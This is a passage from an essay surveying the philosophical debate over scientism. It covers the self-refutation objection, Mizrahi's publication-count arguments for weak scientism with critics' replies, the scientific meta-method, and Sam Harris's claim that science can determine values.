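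The claim that philosophers should use *only* scientific methods is a more direct threat, but only to philosophers who use other methods, and there may be fewer of them than the hostility suggests. In Joshua Knobe's samples of philosophy of mind papers, 62% of those from 1960 to 1999 used only armchair methods, compared with 12% of those from 2009 to 2013. Bryant adds that scientists also use armchair methods, as Einstein did when he imagined experiments with trains.

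Her analysis shows that philosophers can accept even strong scientism and keep their self-respect, but it is less reassuring about their jobs. Rosenberg's narrow version nearly implies the first assumption, and a university administrator who has to cut a budget might make the other two without realizing it.

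## Whether scientism refutes itself and what the success of science shows

An administrator who closes a philosophy department because only science gives knowledge is relying on a claim that doesn't seem to belong to any science. No physicist has measured it and no biologist has observed it. The philosopher Jeroen de Ridder raised this difficulty in 2014, and Mizrahi was still answering him in a defence of scientism published in 2025. The objection goes like this:

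1. Suppose that only science gives knowledge.
2. No science has established that only science gives knowledge.
3. So nobody knows that only science gives knowledge.

This doesn't show that strong scientism is false, since a claim can be true without anybody knowing it. But de Ridder asks why anyone should then assert or believe it. The objection is more serious if strong scientism is the rule "accept only what science has established", because anyone who follows the rule has to stop accepting it.

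Weak scientism allows knowledge from outside science, so its defenders can claim to know that it is true by philosophical argument. They would only have to admit that such knowledge isn't the best kind. Critics answer that if scientific methods are the best way to find out anything, they should also be the best way to find out what we can know, and it is hard to see how physics or biology would help with that.

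The answer works against the claim that science is best for every question, but not against the claim that scientific knowledge is better on the whole. Dutch people, for example, are taller than Italians on the whole, though many Italians are taller than many Dutch people. Mizrahi's argument supports at most the second claim, which doesn't tell us whether science is the best way to answer a particular question.

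### Evidence for scientism

Mizrahi also thinks that science could establish weak scientism. Researchers could sample knowledge from the sciences and other fields, find out which is better, and generalise from the sample, as scientists often do.

The same study would count against *strong* scientism, because any fair sample would include knowledge that doesn't come from science. People know their own names, and a woman who looks out of her window knows that the street is wet. The researchers would have to assume that only science gives knowledge in order to leave such cases out. Mizrahi similarly describes someone who infers from a house's dark windows that nobody is home, and he offers such cases as a reason to prefer the weak thesis.

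Even for the weak thesis, the researchers must first decide what makes one piece of knowledge better than another. Critics say this makes the argument philosophical, not scientific. Mizrahi replies that an argument can use a philosophical assumption without being philosophical, just as William Lane Craig's argument for the existence of God uses the Big Bang theory without being scientific. His reply is fair as a point about labels, but the argument's conclusion is still no better supported than its philosophical assumption.

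Using science to show that science is best also looks circular. Mizrahi answers that logic is in the same position, since nobody can prove that modus ponens is reliable without relying on modus ponens or a similar rule. He argues that if circularity defeats scientism, it defeats all inference as well.

This comparison doesn't help him much. A fortune-teller could ask her crystal ball whether crystal balls are reliable, and the miswired card machine would confirm its own results. A method that fails its own test has a serious problem, but passing is weak evidence in its favour. We accept a circular defence of modus ponens because it is hard to argue about anything without using it, but people who doubt that science is better than history can argue without assuming that it is.

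### A policy, or a broader kind of science

James Ladyman avoids the objection because his scientism is a stance, not something one could know. *Epistemological scientism and the scientific meta-method* (Turunen, Hirvonen and Pättiniemi, 2023) explains that part of this stance is never letting common sense, intuition, religion or tradition overrule science. But Ladyman adopts the stance because science has been so successful, so the case for it depends on the argument from success.

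Hietanen and colleagues give up the narrow and strong version of scientism and defend the other three. If "science" includes careful philosophy, as it did for Quine, then a good philosophical argument for scientism is a scientific argument, and step 2 of the objection may be false.

If science is defined broadly, scientism risks excluding hardly anything. In *Boudry on scientism and "ways of knowing"* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020), the biologist Jerry Coyne counts any profession that uses hypotheses and tests as "science broadly construed", including plumbing and car mechanics. Maarten Boudry is sympathetic to the broad approach, but worries in *Scientism Schmientism* that scientism could become trivial if science includes anything that works. One way to test a version of scientism is to ask what it would exclude.

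| Does this count as science? | Natural sciences only | Natural and human sciences | Coyne's broad sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the light from a star | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dating a battle from soldiers' letters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Working out why a car won't start | No | No | Yes |
| Proving that there is no largest prime number | No | Depends on whether mathematics is included | Not obviously |
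| Consulting an oracle | No | No | No |

Strong scientism is startling in the first column, where it implies that historians know nothing about battles, but in the last column it mostly implies that we shouldn't trust oracles.

Hietanen and colleagues think a broad version of scientism can still exclude something important. They hold that a source of knowledge is acceptable only if people can evaluate how reliable it is, and they use this to reject divine revelation and pure intuition. This requirement would be a problem for metaphysicians who rely on what strikes them as obvious. It might also be a problem for mathematicians, who can check one another's proofs but seem to need something like intuition to choose their axioms. Historians can meet the requirement, and Susan Haack, who thinks all serious inquirers guess at an answer and check it, could probably accept most of this view.

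Massimo Pigliucci, a biologist and philosopher who edited a book on scientism with Boudry, isn't persuaded. In *No Matter How You Put It, Scientism Is Still A Bad Idea* (Blog of the APA, 2020), he says that anyone who thinks science is the only or the best source of knowledge has "an epistemic disease".

### What scientists take for granted

Scientists rely on perception, memory, logic and mathematics, and no science established these before scientists began to use them. A chemist reading a thermometer trusts her eyes and her memory of which flask it is in. If perception and memory give her knowledge by themselves, strong scientism is false. If they don't, it is puzzling how she could build scientific knowledge from them.

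Hietanen and colleagues call this a false dilemma. In *Scientism Schmientism*, Boudry quotes their answer that scientists can start with a poor source of information and refine it into a good one. For example, people first judged heat by touch, then built thermometers that roughly agreed with touch, and eventually trusted the thermometers more than their hands. Scientists also didn't have to know in advance that nature is regular. They could look for regularities and see whether they found any.

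This explains how science could begin without a foundation of certain knowledge. But someone still has to read the thermometer, so scientists improve on perception in particular cases without replacing it. The answer is also less convincing for mathematics. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number didn't begin as a rough guess that later observations improved. Someone who thinks only the natural sciences give knowledge has to say either that Euclid didn't know there is no largest prime or that he was doing natural science.

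Norms of reasoning raise a similar problem. Detectives and physicists both prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well. It is hard to imagine an experiment that could justify this preference, because many theories would fit the result, and we would need some way to choose among them.

Weak scientism has less trouble with this, because it allows that perception and mathematics give us knowledge. Scientific knowledge could still be better than the observations it depends on, just as we can be surer of a story that many fallible witnesses tell independently than of any one witness.

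### The argument from success

The main argument for scientism is that science has succeeded where other kinds of inquiry have not. Ladyman and Ross, for example, say that metaphysicians have produced nothing comparable to the explanations and predictions of scientists.

René van Woudenberg and his co-editors object that science's greater success than the alternatives falls far short of showing that it is the only route to knowledge. Mizrahi agrees that success doesn't prove strong scientism, but he thinks it is good evidence for the weak thesis. The historian Peter Harrison doubts that the success of science supports ontological naturalism. Scientists of the past didn't separate the natural from the supernatural as we do, and Newtonians gave God a role in their physics, so some of science's successes came from people who included God in their explanations.

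In his 2017 paper, Mizrahi argues that scientific knowledge is better in both quantity and quality. He measures quantity by publications and citations. According to the journal-ranking database SCImago, the arts and humanities accounted for only 1% to 3% of American research articles between 1996 and 2014. For citations, he uses a 2014 review by Dahlia Remler.

| Field | Articles that nobody ever cites |
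|---|---|
| Medicine | 12% |
| Natural sciences | 27% |
| Social sciences | 32% |
| Humanities | 82% |

Mizrahi measures quality by how well theories explain things, predict new observations and help us change the world. General relativity does well on all three. It explains the orbit of Mercury, it predicted that massive objects bend light, and satellite navigation would fail if engineers ignored it. He compares the theory with the philosophical claim that there is a world outside our minds, which about 82% of philosophers accepted in an earlier survey. He says this claim predicts nothing new and nobody can build anything with it.

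This comparison is lopsided. Relativity is among the greatest achievements of physics, whereas philosophers discuss the external world, which physicists presumably believe in too, mainly to work out how to answer a sceptic.

Mizrahi answers the complaint that other fields aren't trying to do what physicists do by arguing that all fields try to explain things. He searched JSTOR for "explain" and related words, and found at least one in about 37% of humanities articles, 31% of science and mathematics articles, and 37% of social science articles. This is some evidence that the humanities offer explanations, though an author can also use such a word just to say what the next chapter is about.

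### What the counts measure

Mizrahi can count knowledge only because he uses the word in an unusual way, to mean whatever a discipline produces, as found in its journals and books, rather than justified true belief. Brown (2018), in *Defending Some Objections to Moti Mizrahi's Arguments for Weak Scientism*, objects that this begs the question against people who think knowledge can't be counted. Philosophers also pass on knowledge in conversation and in old books, and much of what appears in philosophy journals, and perhaps in science journals, may not be knowledge.

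Mizrahi's *In Defense of Weak Scientism* answers an earlier version of this objection. He says that researchers in many fields measure research output without controversy, and that teaching shares knowledge but doesn't produce it. Neither point shows that research output *is* knowledge. If two articles contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the count includes both as knowledge. A field that publishes one false result and then ten refutations of it has a count of eleven, though it has learned only that the result was false.

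Brown had also suggested that philosophical knowledge might be harder to get than scientific knowledge, or worth more, if Aristotle was right that a little knowledge of noble things is better than a lot of knowledge of lesser ones. Mizrahi points to the effort and money that went into the Human Genome Project, and asks whether the origin of the universe isn't also a noble subject. He dismisses Brown's suggestions as "what ifs" and says that the question is an empirical one. Brown answers that this assumes empirical evidence is the kind that matters, which is part of what they disagree about.

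Mizrahi is right that Brown hasn't shown philosophical knowledge to be nobler. But Brown doesn't need to, because Mizrahi is the one who claims that the field with more publications has the better knowledge, and counting publications can't support that claim.

Bernard Wills, who teaches humanities at a Canadian university, attacked the same claim in a series of replies. In the last one, *Weak Scientism* (Wills 2018), he points out that commercials outnumber great works of art and have more impact, but aren't superior to them. If Shakespeare scholars suddenly published more than physicists, physics would be no worse. He thinks scientists publish more because companies and armies pay for work that is useful to them, and if so, the number of papers reflects budgets more than methods.

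Mizrahi (2018), in *Why Scientific Knowledge Is Still the Best*, accepts the conclusion about Shakespeare. He says that weak scientism is only a fact about academic research as it is now, not a necessary truth. Wills replies that the thesis then amounts to saying that more is more, which seems right about the quantitative part of the thesis.

Mizrahi's further numbers don't help with this problem. *Weak Scientism Defended Once More* reports that between 1999 and 2017 physicists published on average 54,000 more works a year than either literary scholars or philosophers, and that psychologists published 15,000 more. It also gives each field's h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. The h-index is 927 for physics, 682 for psychology, 161 for philosophy and 67 for literature. But a field with more papers has more chances to be cited, so the h-index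 also partly measures the field's size.

One of the counts also looks wrong. Mizrahi found 971,968 publications in JSTOR for "Standard Model", the main theory of particle physics, against 93,700 for William Shakespeare. The first figure is more than half the total number of science and mathematics articles he had found there for his 2017 paper. The search must have picked up many works unrelated to particle physics.

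Wills also argued, borrowing from Augustine, that counting items of knowledge could never favour science, because a person can know that she exists, know that she knows it, and so on for ever. Mizrahi answered that a scientist can do the same with a scientific fact, so neither kind of knowledge outnumbers the other. Wills replied that a scientist who does this isn't doing science. The dispute shows that we can't compare amounts of knowledge without deciding which knowledge is worth having.

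### Whether one standard fits every subject

Wills had asked by what standard scientific knowledge was supposed to be better. Mizrahi answered that if two fields produce explanations, we can judge their explanations by the same criteria. A good explanation covers a lot, fits what we already know, is simple, and makes testable predictions.

Wills thinks these words change their meaning from one subject to another. Nobody can say whether general relativity is simpler than a theory of how readers respond to novels. A scholar tests an interpretation of James Joyce by reading Joyce closely, without needing to predict anything. Wills's daughter reasoned backwards from the composer Scriabin's "Prometheus chord" to how he might have arrived at it, and since there is only one such chord, she had no future ones to predict.

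One of Mizrahi's own examples supports Wills here. Geologists prefer the theory that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs to the theory that volcanoes did, because the meteorite explains more of the traces, such as a layer of iridium and grains of shocked quartz. Like historians, they reasoned backwards from traces to a single event. Their theory had the further advantage of giving them a reason to look for a crater, which they found in Mexico. But a historian's theory can also give her a reason to look for a letter, which she then finds in an archive. Some scientific theories are much easier to test than most work in the humanities, but ease of testing doesn't separate the sciences from the humanities.

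Wills also has a political objection. Many of his students are Mi'kmaq, and he says ranking science above what their elders know helps justify letting outsiders decide what happens to indigenous people. Mizrahi answers that weak scientism counts non-scientists as knowers, and that a thesis isn't false because someone benefits from it. He is right about that, but Wills has a point about how people might use the thesis. Even if scientific knowledge is better on the whole, someone who has fished a river for fifty years may know more about that river than a visiting biologist.

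Poliseli and Russo, in *Philosophy of science in practice and weak scientism together apart*, reject any general ranking of knowledge and think we should choose the method that suits the question. To understand how social conditions make people ill, for instance, public health researchers need both biology and social science, and Russo and a colleague have used philosophical work on the idea of a mechanism to combine the two. Poliseli and Russo mistakenly say that weak scientism ranks armchair methods highest, the reverse of Mizrahi's view, but their objection doesn't depend on this. They build on *Scientism or Interdisciplinarity?* (2019), where Bishop holds that philosophers who borrow scientific methods are being interdisciplinary, not scientistic.

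They do allow that some methods are better than others for a given question. Mizrahi could reply that scientific methods are better for most questions. To find out, we would have to list the questions worth asking and decide how much each matters, and it isn't clear that any science could do that.

### The scientific meta-method

Turunen and colleagues have more sympathy for scientism but think the argument from success is incomplete. If we don't know why science has succeeded, we can't tell whether to expect the same success in unclear cases such as string theory, which some physicists regard as excellent physics and others as close to pseudoscience. So anyone who says that science is superior has to say what makes something science.

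A list of approved methods isn't enough to define science, because scientists keep inventing new methods and we would need a rule for adding them. Ladyman and Ross rely on institutions instead, defining science as roughly what "serious" funding bodies support. Turunen and colleagues ask which funding bodies are serious. If they are the ones that fund real science, the definition is circular.

Turunen and colleagues' own answer is a "meta-method", a standard for judging methods. Inquirers should make their reasons available for others to evaluate, as physicists do when they describe their equipment and historians do when they cite documents. They conclude that the meta-method supports a weak and broad scientism. Anyone who wants to exclude the humanities needs a further argument. So does anyone who thinks that science is the *only* source of knowledge, because reasons can be more or less open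 to evaluation.

This is probably the best reply to the charge that scientism refutes itself, because the principle meets its own standard. Its defenders give reasons for it that other people can evaluate. But a man who has a headache knows it better than anyone who examines him, although nobody else can check his evidence directly. And a woman who can see the sun shining should trust her eyes over a weather report that says it is overcast. Turunen and colleagues say that research gives us a better grasp of the weather than a glance outside does, but this is true only when we want to know something like why the sun is out, not whether it is.

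### Sam Harris on science and values

Pigliucci has argued that scientism, taken to its logical extreme, leads to nihilism. Mizrahi replies that scientists rely on values such as accuracy and simplicity, so nobody can accept science and reject all values. But relying on a value isn't the same as establishing it, and valuing accuracy doesn't tell anyone how to treat other people. Sam Harris thinks science can tell us that too. The argument of his book *The Moral Landscape* (2010) is roughly this:

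1. What is good or bad depends entirely on the well-being of conscious creatures.
2. Their well-being depends on facts about their brains and the world around them.
3. Scientists can study those facts.
4. So scientists can, in principle, discover what is good or bad.

The second and third premises are plausible, at least for naturalists, but no experiment establishes the first. Suppose researchers could measure everyone's well-being exactly, and found that secretly breaking promises to the dying raised the total slightly. Their measurements would not establish whether breaking those promises was right, or whether a world with more well-being is better than one with slightly less, shared more equally.

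Harris defends the premise by asking us to imagine the worst possible misery for everyone. If the word "bad" means anything, he says, it applies to this, and anything that moves us away from it is better. Nearly everyone would agree that such a world is bad, including people who also care about honesty or fairness, so the example doesn't show that *only* well-being matters. It also doesn't help us choose between two worlds that are both far from the worst one.

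He also compares morality to health. Nobody can define health exactly, and doctors don't have to prove that it is worth having before they practise medicine. The comparison is good, but it suggests a more modest conclusion than his. A doctor can tell a patient that giving up wine would add a year to his life, but her medical knowledge doesn't settle whether he ought to give it up. Like Quine's engineering "ought", this one depends on a goal that the expert doesn't supply.

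Harris's best reply is that every science depends on values it can't prove. If someone doesn't value evidence, we can't use evidence to persuade him that he should. Harris thinks it is unfair to demand a proof from a science of morality that nobody demands from physics. This reply may show that his premise is no less justified than the assumptions of physics, but in making it he concedes that the premise isn't a scientific result. The two cases also differ, because someone who rejects evidence can't do physics or any other kind of inquiry, whereas someone can accept every finding in neuroscience and still think that fairness matters as well as well-being.

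In 2013 Harris invited his critics to refute the book in an essay contest. The winner, a philosophy teacher named Ryan Born, argued that Harris's basic claims about value were philosophical, not scientific. Harris answered that he didn't sharply distinguish the two. He had already written in a note to the book that he didn't mean to separate science strictly from other subjects that deal with facts, such as history. On this broad reading, the claim that science can determine human values means that we can work out how to live by thinking carefully about the facts. Many of the moral philosophers who disagree with Harris would accept that.
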